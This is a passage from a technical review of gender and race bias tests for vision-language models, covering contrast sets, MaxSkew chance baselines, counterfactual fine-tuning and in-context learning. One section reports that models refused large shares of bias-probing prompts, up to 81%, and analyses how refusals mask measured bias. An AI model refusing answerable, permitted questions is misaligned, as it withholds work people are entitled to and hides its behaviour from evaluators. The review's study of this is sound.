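Equalising the numbers of men and women changes no model's MaxSkew@25 by more than 0.01. Moving to the contrast set has a larger effect, with scores of 0.23 to 0.29 on the photographs but 0.22 to 0.24 on GenSynth. OpenCLIP's score does not rise here when its training data grows from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, although Al Sahili and colleagues report that the larger dataset makes it more biased.

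Smith and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that measured gender bias largely reflects background and other spurious associations, not gender itself. The narrower range does suggest that scenery explains much of the difference between models on the photographs. But scenery doesn't explain why all five models still score above 0.2 when every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman.

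The last row of the table shows the problem, using a calculation that Smith and colleagues don't make. A ranker that ignored the person would give both versions of a scene the same score, so its top 25 would hold 12 complete pairs and one unpaired image. That 13 to 12 split gives a score of ln(13/12.5), or about 0.04. At K = 100, the ranker would return 50 pairs and score zero. CLIP's scores correspond to splits of about 16 to 9 at K = 25 and 60 to 40 at K = 100.

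The same calculation shows that CLIP must be reacting to something inside the edited box, and not only to the scene as the word counter does. Both versions of a GenSynth scene have the same neutral captions, so the word counter would score about 0.04, whereas CLIP scores 0.23. The COCO photographs couldn't show whether CLIP was reacting only to the scene.

Some of that reaction could be noise. If the editor leaves one version slightly sharper or better lit, a model may rank it higher regardless of the person's gender. Enough noise would completely separate the paired images in the ranking and raise the score to that of a random ranking, 0.145. The score should not go higher on average, because the noise would favour men as often as women. CLIP's score is clearly above 0.145 at both values of K, so at least part of it reflects a consistent preference for one gender on many queries.

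That lean may still not be a reaction to gender. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023), a study of search rather than fairness, reports that text-to-image search models rank AI-generated images above equally relevant real ones because the generated images lead the encoder to store extra information. In GenSynth, the version that changes the person's gender is more heavily edited than the one that keeps it. Most of the skateboarders were originally men, so the heavily edited skateboarding images mostly show women. A model that ranks heavily edited images lower would therefore return more men for "a person on a skateboard", as a model with the stereotype would. One that ranks them higher would return more women, and MaxSkew would rise in both cases.

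CLIP-clip offers a hint that such traces matter. Removing the dimensions that carry the most information about gender lowers CLIP's MaxSkew@25 by 0.04 on the photographs but by only 0.01 on GenSynth. If CLIP's score on GenSynth came mainly from recognising men and women, the removal should have helped more, unless the remaining dimensions still hold plenty of information about gender. (DebiasCLIP scores slightly worse than plain CLIP on both sets, but it has a different image encoder, so the comparison says little about the debiasing.)

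Breaking down the results by the gender of the person originally photographed would separate the two explanations. If CLIP favours men on skateboards even in scenes that originally showed a woman, editing traces can't be the reason. Smith and colleagues report only MaxSkew for this test, which doesn't show whether CLIP favoured men or women. The GenSynth results show that scenery cannot account for most of CLIP's score on the set, but they don't show how much of the rest is gender bias.

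### Six models and twelve groups

Howard and colleagues used SocialCounterfactuals to test six models that match images with text: CLIP, OpenCLIP, ALIP, FLAVA, LaCLIP and SLIP. For each occupation, they averaged the text vectors of several neutral phrases, such as "a photo of a doctor", into a single query. They then searched all the images of that occupation and retrieved as many as there were groups, so 12 images for the 12 combinations of race and gender.

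They report that all six models are significantly skewed, with CLIP and FLAVA the least. The skew values are high compared with those from GenSynth. CLIP's average MaxSkew@12 for race and gender is 1.02 on the 20% of occupations that Howard and colleagues later held out as a test set.

They give no chance level, but it can be calculated. With 12 groups and 12 images, the desired share is one image per group, so MaxSkew@12 is the logarithm of the largest group's count. In 12 random draws from equal groups, that count is 2 with probability 0.31, 3 with probability 0.52, and 4 or more with probability 0.16. The average MaxSkew@12 by chance is therefore 1.02, the same as CLIP's score.

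The table extends the calculation to the other two kinds of set in the dataset. The reported scores are for the three models that Howard and colleagues later retrained, measured before retraining.

| Attributes varied | Groups, and images retrieved | Random (calculated) | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
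| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | about 1.2 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.55 |

In every row, the average scores for CLIP and FLAVA are at or below the level expected from picking images at random. With about 30 test occupations, the average for a random ranking would vary by around 0.05 either way, and FLAVA's 0.98 is within that range. ALIP scores 0.3 to 0.4 above the chance level in every row, which supports a claim of skew. For race and gender, its score corresponds to about four of 12 images coming from the largest group, compared with the usual two or three by chance.

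The differences in chance level also weaken two of the paper's comparisons. Howard and colleagues say that the pre-trained models show the strongest bias on physical characteristics and race, but that combination has the most groups and therefore the highest chance level. They also note that CLIP scores only 0.27 on VisoGender, a set of 690 real photographs of people at work, and take this as a sign that their own dataset reveals much more skew. But VisoGender compares only two genders, and the highest possible score is ln 2, or 0.69, with two equal groups and ln 12, or 2.48, with 12.

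A random ranking isn't the only sensible baseline, though. A ranker that ignored the person would retrieve a whole contrast set, one image from each group, and score ln 1 = 0. An average of 1.02 is large by comparison, so it would be wrong to conclude that CLIP is unbiased.

CLIP seems to behave like the blind ranker some of the time. Howard and colleagues found that CLIP and FLAVA each scored exactly zero on several occupations in all three parts of the dataset. For race and gender, a random ranking would score zero on an occupation about once in 18,600 tries. The zeros can't be due to these occupations having only 12 images to choose from, because then every model would have scored zero on them, and SLIP never did. CLIP's average therefore probably combines occupations where it returns whole sets with others where it is more skewed than chance. A list of scores by occupation, beside both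 baselines, would be more informative than the average.

Which baseline is fairer depends on how alike the images in a set are. If they differ only in race and gender, any score above zero is a reaction to race or gender. If small accidental differences remain, such as a hand or a fold in a coat, a model may rank the images by those, and its score may move towards the chance level even if race and gender don't affect the ranking. The query does little to distinguish the images. Howard and colleagues mention that Stable Diffusion draws both paediatricians and audiologists as generic doctors in coats or scrubs, so hundreds of images may match the word "doctor" almost equally well.

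Chance could also explain some of their results for doctors. CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women. A random draw of 12 images from 12 equal groups contains no Black woman 35% of the time, and on average it misses about four of the 12 groups. The results for ALIP, LaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SLIP are harder to attribute to chance. All four returned mostly men, with OpenCLIP favouring Asian men and the other three Indian men. Even so, the example covers only one occupation, with 12 images per model.

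Howard and colleagues also measured gender skew separately for each race, averaged over occupations. This is better evidence because it uses many more searches. CLIP's score was nearly twice as high for images of Indian people as for images of Latino people. FLAVA was also most skewed on Indian people, while ALIP and SLIP were most skewed on Middle Eastern people. But the chance level for two genders and 12 images is 0.19, and all the scores are below 0.5, so the ratio between two scores is not the ratio between the biases. CLIP's bias could be much more than twice as large for Indian people as for Latino people if its score for Latino people is close to chance.

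Retrieving more images per query would reduce the role of luck. SISPI (*Social Inclusive Synthetic Professionals Images*, 2025) suits this better than most sets. It has 49,664 images made with Stable Diffusion XL, covering 194 professions, two genders and four ethnicities, with 32 images for each combination. Its makers started the images of different groups from the same random noise to keep everything else roughly equal. A search that returned 100 of a profession's 256 images would have a chance level of roughly 0.3 for the eight groups.

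### Asking generative models about edited faces

Generative models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can ask the same question about two versions of a photograph and compare the answers. PAIRS (2024), GenderBias-VL (2025) and a large follow-up to SocialCounterfactuals all did this with matched images. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues ran one of the most tightly controlled tests, using their FOCUS images, in which only the face changes. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2 on three tasks.

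The task with the largest effects shows a model two versions of the same photograph and asks which person probably earns more, which is better educated, or which would be more comfortable to approach for directions. With ten combinations of race and gender, each photograph gives 45 pairs, and the 48 photographs give 2,160 pairs per question. Chen and colleagues showed the model every pair in both orders and kept a pair only if the model chose the same person both times.

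They report how far the results for each pair of groups are from an even split. Adding one half to this gives the average share of comparisons won by the leading group in each pair.

| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL | 88% | 75% | 79% |

The models favoured men over women on income, and very often ranked Black women last and White men near the top. They favoured women on who would be comfortable to approach. Each pair of groups was compared at most 48 times, but chance alone would produce averages of only 55–60%, so it doesn't explain these results.

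The prompt tells the model that it is taking part in an academic study of stereotypes and instructs it to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that has learned what people tend to assume about Black women's incomes, and follows the instruction, will put Black women last. The results are evidence that the models have learned the stereotypes and can apply them to a face, but not that they would do so when asked to help with a loan application.

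Forced choice also exaggerates small differences in a model's predictions. If a model rates one face as slightly more likely to belong to a high earner and must choose between the two, it may pick that face every time. The win rate would then be 100%, even though the difference might amount to only a few dollars of income.

The other two tasks use one image at a time, so they show the size of a difference as well as its direction. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education. All the models with usable answers guessed higher salaries for men than for women, and GPT-5 had the largest gap. (DeepSeek-VL2 mostly repeated the same answer.) Leaving out any one photograph never reversed a gender gap.

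The gaps are still uncertain. Chen and colleagues resampled their 48 photographs to see how much the results depend on which ones they had chosen. The interval for the gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the interval for the race gap did so in four. They put more weight on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of each group's answers with the distribution for everyone. Its intervals excluded zero in all eight cases. But this divergence can't be negative, and chance differences between groups make it positive, so an interval above zero is almost guaranteed.

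The divergence is more useful for comparing two sets of images. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini the same questions about VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs in which settings and clothes vary freely. For salary, the divergence for men was 11.7 on the ordinary photographs and 4.7 on the edited ones, and for Black people it was 19.4 and 3.9. The divergence was larger on the ordinary photographs in 11 of the 14 comparisons across gender, race and question. This is consistent with uncontrolled surroundings inflating measured differences, and with the finding in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* that altering the surroundings changes the scores. But the two sets also differ in their photographs and occupations, so controlling the backgrounds may not account for all of the drop.

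In the third task, which is the closest to a real decision, the model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary given an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Chen and colleagues removed names and gendered words from 50 biographies for each occupation and paired every biography with every portrait, producing 24,000 cases. They tested whether race or gender shifted the recommendations, both for each occupation and overall.

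Llama's recommendations depended on the apparent race of the person in the portrait in all six occupations (p < 0.05 in each, and p < 0.001 overall), but on gender only for cooks. Gemini showed no significant effect overall, though race mattered for cooks, nurses and teachers, and gender for cooks and lawyers. For GPT-5, one of the 18 tests by occupation gave p < 0.05, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 therefore showed no clear bias when asked to set a salary, although it ranked groups by income almost deterministically when told to think of stereotypes.

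Even the results for Llama are probably less certain than the p-values indicate. Each occupation has eight photographs, and each edited portrait appears with all 50 biographies. If the editor happened to make one Black woman look younger than the other versions of her photograph, that accident would enter the data 50 times. The statistical tests group the ten portraits made from one photograph and shown with one biography, but they treat the 50 biographies as separate evidence.

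Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that disparities persist under strict visual control and vary with the task. The variation is the more important finding, because a ranking of these models by bias would differ for each of the three tasks.

### When models decline to answer

All of these tests require models to answer, but models increasingly refuse. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their pairwise comparisons, and 87% of the discarded comparisons were refusals. They discarded 9% of comparisons for the question about education, 13% for income and 35% for whom to approach. For the last question, the share of usable answers differed by about 11 percentage points between races but was the same for men and women.

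Discarding refusals changes what a win rate means. Suppose a model refuses 35% of comparisons and a group wins 75% of the rest. Counting each refusal as a tie would lower the group's win rate to 66%. Discarding pairs where the model changed its answer when the order changed has a similar effect, since a model with no preference is the most likely to switch, but here that removed only about 2% of the pairs. If a model refuses more often when one of the faces is Black, the remaining comparisons also over-represent the other races.

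In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) measured how common refusals have become. They drew 300 prompts at random from each of four benchmarks and checked the answers by hand. One benchmark was PAIRS, Fraser and Kiritchenko's set of parallel images that vary race and gender, with questions such as whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. On PAIRS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% of the prompts, InternVL3.5 61%, GPT-5 52%, Gemma 3 41% and Qwen2.5-VL 35%. On the other three benchmarks, refusal rates ranged from 49% to 100%.

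At an 81% refusal rate, a test with 100 images of men and 100 of women would yield about 19 answers per group. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points, so a real difference of 20 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. A model can therefore look unbiased because it rarely answers.

But these rates count "unsure" as a refusal, even though it is the best answer to many of the questions. Nobody can tell from a photograph who is more intelligent, for example. A model that answers "unsure" for men and women alike has treated them equally, and removing those answers from the data removes the evidence for that. It would be better to report each group's refusal rate as a separate result. On a contrast set, a model that refuses to guess a Black woman's job but guesses that of a White man in the same room is treating them differently.

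Hirota and colleagues solve the problem of missing answers differently, by making requests that don't concern the person in the photograph. The user attaches a portrait with a remark such as "I've attached my photo" and then asks for a short story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term, or the answer to an exam question. Because of this change, refusals fell to zero in all five models checked. If the outputs still differ between groups of users, the model must be using the photograph.

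For gender, their score is the difference between two shares, multiplied by 100. If a job appears in 75 stories written for men and 25 written for women, it scores 50. They averaged these scores over all the jobs, personality traits and other details that a language model extracted from the stories. For explanations, a language model judged which of the two versions was more technical, and it agreed with human judges in 97 of 100 cases.

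Averaged over gender and race, the 20 models scored 27.2 on stories, 4.7 on explanations and 1.5 on exam questions. On stories, the four proprietary models averaged 19.0 and the 16 open ones 29.3. Gender scores for stories were lowest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (14.3) and GPT-5 (14.5) and highest for one version of InternVL3.5 (48.0). In its stories, GPT-4o tended to write about mechanics for men and nurses for women.

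These scores also have a chance level, which the paper doesn't report. A job that appears in ten stories will score about 25 on average even if the model ignores the photograph, and one that appears in 100 will score about 8. Stories contain many rare jobs, so part of GPT-5's 14.5 could be due to chance, though InternVL3.5's 48.0 is much less likely to be. In the explanation task, 20 terms and 100 portraits per group give about 2,000 comparisons for each subject. If these are pooled, chance would produce a gender score of around 1.8. The lowest model score is 2.3, barely higher, but the highest is 14.4. For exam questions, GPT-5's gender score of 0.5 amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 100.

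When a model writes a story for a female user, Hirota and colleagues allow it to make the character female. They regard this as harmless personalisation and leave the character's gender out of the score. A model that does this and then makes its female characters nurses will get a high score. The stereotype is real, but it may be about fictional characters rather than users, and the model might write the same story for a man who asked for a heroine. Comparing jobs only among female characters would show whether the user's appearance also matters.

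The portraits come from FairFace and show different people, so the method isn't a contrast-set test. Hirota and colleagues matched the groups on age, and on race when they compared genders, but not on expression, makeup, glasses or picture quality. They did check that the stories depend less on the background than image descriptions do. A tester could instead attach the edited versions of one photograph. The test would then have both the matched images of FOCUS and questions that the models are willing to answer.

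## Training models on contrast sets

If a contrast set shows every kitchen once with a man and once with a woman, and both images have the caption "a person cooking", gender no longer helps a CLIP-type model match the caption to the right image. Further training should weaken any link the model has learned between cooking and women. Because training from scratch is expensive, most researchers fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new images.

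### From generated images to real photographs

Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA on SocialCounterfactuals, with a separate run for each pair of attributes. They tested the models on the 20% of occupations they had held out of training. The table shows the average MaxSkew before and after fine-tuning.

| Attributes varied | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 → 0.77 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 1.40 → 1.16 |
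| Physical characteristic and gender | 0.87 → 0.71 | 0.92 → 0.81 | 1.28 → 1.02 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.55 → 1.13 |

All nine scores fell. For race and gender, CLIP's score fell from 1.02, the same as a random ranking, to 0.77. In a typical search returning 12 images, the largest group shrank from about 2.8 images to 2.2. A model scores below chance only if it ranks the images of a set close together, so CLIP moved towards a ranker that ignores the person, which would score zero. ALIP's score of 1.16 is still above chance.

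The new occupations are a good test of whether the effect carries over to other jobs, but their images came from the same generator and passed the same filters. Howard and colleagues therefore also tested the CLIP model trained on race and gender with two sets of real photographs. The model's MaxSkew fell by 19% on VisoGender (from 0.269 to 0.219, though the paper prints 15%) and by 12% on PATA (from 0.323 to 0.283), compared with 25% on the generated images.

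The VisoGender result may be better than it looks. The set has about 30 photographs per occupation. If half of those showed men and each search returned ten of the 30, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.17. Training would then have removed about half of the skew above that level.

Fine-tuning also made CLIP worse at naming what is in a picture. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.4% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by two to four points on three similar tests. On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked the right caption first more often (69.2%, up from 67.1%) but the right image first less often (67.3%, down from 69.4%).

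Howard and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy because biases can be shortcuts that help a model score well. That could explain a loss on photographs of people, but almost none of ImageNet's categories are about people. Forgetting is a likelier cause, since a network that trains only on generated pictures of people at work may get worse at recognising dogs and teapots. If so, the loss comes from the narrow training data rather than from reducing bias.

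A useful comparison would be a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on the same number of unmatched generated images of people at work. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the lower skew comes from matching the images and how much comes from training on any mixed group of generated people.

### Pulling the versions of a scene together

Abdel Magid and colleagues tried to use the matching directly. They fine-tuned CLIP on their roughly 200,000 generated images and neutral captions. Each training step used 512 captions and three images for each caption. Besides CLIP's usual loss, which compares images with captions, they added one that compares images with each other. If images i and j show different people in the same scene, and zᵢ and zⱼ are their vectors, the loss for the pair is

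ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every image in the batch except i, and τ is a scale that the model learns. The loss is small when two chefs in the same kitchen have similar vectors and the rest of the batch has different ones. It therefore rewards the image encoder for ignoring whatever distinguishes the two chefs. The total loss is a weighted sum,

L = β₁ L_CLIP + β₀ L_cf

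where L_cf adds up the losses of all such pairs.

The added loss made little difference. MaxSkew for race on PATA was 0.41 with CLIP's usual loss alone and 0.39 with both losses at equal weight, so most of the benefit seems to come from the images and their neutral captions. More images helped somewhat. MaxSkew for race on FairFace was 0.30 with 25,000 images of professions and 0.25 with 100,000, compared with about 0.41 for the original CLIP. All these runs also included the 100,000 images on other subjects, so 25,000 images of professions might not be enough by themselves.

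To limit forgetting, Abdel Magid and colleagues blended the old model with the new one. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Each weight in the final model is an average,

θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

so α = 0 gives the original CLIP and α = 1 the fully fine-tuned model. A user can choose any value in between without training again. The main results use α = 0.5. They cover two versions of CLIP, B/32 and B/16, which divide an image into patches of 32 × 32 or 16 × 16 pixels.

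| Test photographs | Model | MaxSkew, race | MaxSkew, gender | MaxSkew, race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | B/32 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| FairFace | B/16 | 0.41 → 0.25 | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.41 |
| PATA | B/32 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.70 |
| PATA | B/16 | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.63 |

The 40–66% improvement claimed in the abstract for MaxSkew and two related measures fits the B/16 model's results on FairFace. On PATA, the reductions in MaxSkew range from 0% to 28%.

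Part of the difference may come from chance. The comparison of the two losses used the top 24 PATA images. If the main PATA scores also use the top 24, a random ranking would score roughly 0.4 for race, 0.14 for gender and 0.7 for both together. Most of the fine-tuned models' PATA scores are near or below those levels, so there was little bias left to remove. On FairFace, where searches return 1,000 images, chance adds only about 0.02 for gender and 0.1 for race.

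The content of the photographs probably matters too. FairFace portraits show little except a face, so a model ranking them for "flight attendant" has to rely on the face, which the training discourages. PATA photographs also show clothes and surroundings, which the training encourages the model to use. If those differ between men and women, a model that has learned to ignore faces will still return uneven results, as the word counter did on COCO.

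Abdel Magid and colleagues' model did about as well as the original on Flickr but worse on ImageNet, although they say that it performs similarly on other tasks. On Flickr, the right image was among the top five in 83% of searches before training on contrast sets and 82% after for B/32, and in 86% both times for B/16. ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 61% for B/16 and from 63% to 55% for B/32, even after half of the weight had gone back to the original model. With α at 0.2 or below, ImageNet accuracy did not suffer, but the skew also fell less.

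The model did get better at searching for people. On PATA, the share of correct results rose by two to six percentage points for all ten combinations of race and gender, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from eight points to six.

A model trained to ignore a person's gender may fail when the user asks for "a female doctor". The stable Flickr scores are reassuring because many of those captions mention a man or a woman, but a model can often find the right photograph from the other words. Searching a contrast set with captions that specify gender would test this directly.

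### Why adding generated images to real ones can fail

In their 2024 study of resampling, Hirota and colleagues compared training on generated images alone with training on a mix of generated images and original photographs. Both training sets contain every scene once with each gender, but in the mixed set one of the two versions is the original photograph. They trained models that list the objects in a photograph and models that write captions, and tested them on 13,487 real COCO photographs.

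They measured bias in two ways. Leakage is about the objects in the model's answers. A separate classifier tries to guess a person's gender from a list of objects, and its score is its average confidence in the right gender, counting wrong guesses as zero. Then

leakage = score from the model's lists − score from the human labels

If the classifier scores 60 on the human labels and 73 on the model's lists, the leakage is 13 points. A model that predicts ties on men who aren't wearing any would increase the leakage.

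To measure ratio, the researchers mask the people in the test photographs and count how often the model still predicts a man and how often it predicts a woman. The ratio is the larger count divided by the smaller, so 1 means the counts are equal. The table gives averages over five training runs for three object-listing models.

| Training images | ResNet-50, ratio | ResNet-50, leakage | Swin-T, ratio | Swin-T, leakage | ConvNeXt-B, ratio | ConvNeXt-B, leakage |
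|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 6.3 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 18.2 |
| Mixed | 4.6 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| Generated only | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

Training on generated images alone gave the best result in every column and lowered accuracy at listing objects by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The captioning models followed the same pattern. For example, BLIP-2's ratio was 5.7 after training on the original photographs, 2.9 on the mixture and 1.2 on generated images alone.

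The mixture can do worse, even though it is just as balanced, because gender is correlated with whether an image is generated. Suppose that 90 men and 10 women skateboard in the real photographs. Adding the missing counterparts means adding 90 generated women and 10 generated men, which makes 100 of each. Then 90% of the women but only 10% of the men are generated. If the generator leaves any trace, such as unusually smooth skin, a model can use it to predict gender with 90% accuracy.

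A model that uses traces of image generation to tell the added images from real photographs still learns that a skateboarder in a real photograph is a man nine times out of ten, as in the original data. The test photographs are all real, so the added images teach the model almost nothing about them. When the training set contains only generated images, the traces appear on both men and women, so they don't help the model predict gender.

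Hirota and colleagues tested this explanation by redrawing one random body part, such as a hand or the head, in each test photograph. This adds traces of generation without changing anyone's gender. The people were visible this time, and the test set has 2.3 men for every woman. After training on the mixture, ResNet-50 predicted 3.7 men per woman on the original photographs and 1.5 on the altered ones. The ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6 for Swin-T and from 2.5 to 0.8 for the captioning model ClipCap, so both predicted more women than men on the altered photographs. After training on generated images alone, no model's ratio differed by more than 0.1 between the original and altered photographs.

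This is strong evidence that the models used the traces. The evidence is weaker for BLIP-2, which only went from 2.3 to 1.8, although its ratio with masked people was also much worse after mixed training. Something else may have contributed to BLIP-2's result.

The advantage of generated images is also less clear than the ratio suggests. The ratio mostly measures which gender a model predicts when the person is masked, and opposite errors cancel out. A model that predicts "man" for every masked skateboarder and "woman" for every masked cook could get a perfect score of 1. Opposite errors are less likely to cancel out in the leakage score, where the mixture came close to the generated set for ResNet-50 (8.1 against 7.5) but not for ConvNeXt-B.

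Training on generated images also caused models to predict too few men. With the people visible, a correct model should predict 2.3 men per woman, but these models predicted 1.7 to 2.1, so the men's share of predictions was two to seven percentage points too low. When trained on the original photographs, ResNet-50 put the men's share eight points too high, but the two captioning models predicted the correct proportion.

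Howard and colleagues suggest mixing real data with their generated images to reduce the loss of accuracy. The skateboarding example shows that real photographs of people can give the model new clues to their gender. Adding real photographs of dogs and teapots might prevent forgetting without this risk, which applies only to photographs of people.

### Mixtures with locally edited photographs

Editing only bare skin should leave fewer traces than redrawing a whole person. Sirotkin and colleagues first checked whether such edits harm general training. They replaced half or all of the photographs of people in Conceptual Captions with pairs of edited ones, then trained CLIP from scratch on the result. ImageNet accuracy rose, possibly because replacing each photograph with two gave the fully edited version about 28% more images.

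The researchers then fine-tuned a CLIP-type model, pre-trained on 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, on different mixtures of real and edited images of people. One measure, person preference, is the share of photographs that the model matches better with "a photo of a person" than with "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman", whichever applies. For the original model, this share was 73% for photographs of men and 5% for photographs of women, as if men were the default kind of person.

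| Images used for fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | "Person" preferred, men | "Person" preferred, women | Men recognised | Women recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 73% | 5% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Real men and women | 70.0% | 39% | 9% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| Real women, men edited from women | 69.1% | 100% | 85% | 81.1% | 100% |
| Real women, men edited from men | 69.6% | 99% | 22% | 88.1% | 100% |
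| Real men, women edited from men | 69.2% | 99% | 98% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Real men, women edited from women | 69.5% | 84% | 96% | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Edited only, gender changed | 67.7% | 98% | 73% | 29.5% | 98.3% |
| Edited only, gender kept | 68.5% | 98% | 19% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| All real and edited images | 63.3% | 3% | 7% | 97.1% | 91.2% |

The best training mixture combined real photographs of men with images of women edited from photographs of men. It nearly eliminated the gap in person preference, and the model still recognised both genders about equally well. Training on real photographs alone also narrowed the gap, from 68 points to 30.

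The results only partly fit the explanation about editing traces. A model trained on only real women and edited men should have learned that people without traces are women, and it did misread 12–19% of the men. Training on real men and edited women should likewise have made it misread women, but it recognised 97–100% of them.

Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that clothing causes the errors, since a man edited from a woman keeps her dress and hair. This could explain why the model recognised only 29.5% of men after training on images in which every person's gender had been changed. But the women in those images wore men's clothes, so the model should have misread women too, and it recognised 98.3% of them. The clothing explanation doesn't account for the models' tendency to answer "woman".

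A model that often fails to recognise men may still identify their occupations about as accurately as women's. Sirotkin and colleagues also measured how often each model identified the right occupation in FACET's photographs. The original model had gaps of more than seven points between men and women for nurses and dancers. The model that recognised 29.5% of men almost eliminated the gaps for doctors, nurses and patients. Training on balanced real photographs removed the gap only for dancers and increased the total gap across all occupations. Accuracy at naming gender and fairness across occupations are separate goals, so a study that reports only one can mislead.

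According to the abstract, fine-tuning preserves ImageNet performance. Performance fell by about a point or less when the training set combined real images of one gender with edited images of the other. It fell by seven points when the set combined all the real and edited images, and the occupation gaps did not narrow. It isn't clear that mixing caused this loss, because that set was also the largest, and 30 passes through a larger set give a model more opportunity to forget its earlier training.

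### Generated images first, real photographs second

Training on generated and real images at different times also avoids the trace problem. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated images from every group. They then trained only its last layer, which turns the image's features into an answer, on the real photographs. Because the classifier learns its features from generated images alone, traces can't predict the group. The real photographs are still unbalanced, but they can change only how the classifier combines those features.

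One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with few blond men. Another was to recognise gender in UTKFace, where the women are mostly adults and the men mostly children. The researchers also made versions in which 99.9% of the photographs follow the pattern. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-performing group, such as blond men.

| Training | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
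|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group-DRO, real photographs only | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Generated, then the whole model on real | 68.9% | 22.8% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Generated, then the last layer on real | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| The same, with an adapted generator | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

Group-DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest error. It outperforms training with generated images on the original datasets, so generating thousands of portraits isn't worth the effort if the photographs include a reasonable number of blond men. When almost none remain, Group-DRO has too few examples to learn from, but an image generator can still produce pictures of blond men using what it learned from other data.

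The third row of results comes from an earlier method, *From Fake to Real* (2023), which retrains the whole classifier on the real photographs. On CelebA, retraining only the last layer gave better results, which is consistent with full retraining bringing the bias back. The adapted generator trains on samples of each group, sorted into clusters of similar faces, so that its output looks more like the real collection. This usually helps, but on the extreme version of UTKFace it did worse than the unmodified generator, and many of the pictures were irrelevant.

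The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy across the CelebA groups, from 94.9% with ordinary training to 88.4% with the adapted generator. Basu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their images are balanced by group but not matched scene by scene. The two-stage order would be easy to try with a contrast set and a CLIP-type model, and it might avoid the problem Hirota and colleagues found.

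### Correcting a model without retraining it

Generative vision-language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, such as a few captioned images followed by a new image to caption. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) found that the gender of the people in the examples affects the answer. With eight examples showing women, MiniCPM's pronoun error rate on VisoGender went from 27.5 points higher for women to 27.2 points higher for men.

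The effect was much smaller for captions of COCO photographs. With no examples, the model Phi-3.5-vision had an error rate 0.09 points higher for women than for men. The gap grew to 1.88 points with eight male examples, and reversed to 2.14 points with eight female ones. Four of each left a gap of 0.75 points against women, so balanced examples were better than one-sided ones but no better than none. (Examples did make the captions much more like those people write.)

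Xiang and colleagues then replaced the photographs in the one-sided prompts with images that two generators produced from the same captions. They tested every combination of four models, two generators and two prompt lengths, once with male examples and once with female examples. The error gap shrank in 24 of the 32 comparisons, but nearly all the changes were 0.3 points or less. A change of 0.3 points is about three of the 1,065 test photographs of each gender.

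Most models also mentioned gender less often after they were given generated images. Xiang and colleagues therefore counted only the captions that did mention it, to check that the models weren't making fewer errors just by avoiding gender. This is only a partial check, because if a model writes "person" when its confidence is low, the remaining captions describe the easier photographs, and errors will fall even if the model treats men and women as before. The generated examples also weren't contrast sets. A test closer to contrast sets would give the model the same scene with a man and with a woman, under the same caption.

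An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, looked for the parts of a model that respond to gender, race or age. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an image's vector as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. They call an entry in this list a social neuron if it is active for nearly all images of one group but not for those of other groups. They set the social neurons to zero and convert the list back into a vector, which then contains less information about the group. They usually mix 60% of this edited vector with 40% of the original.

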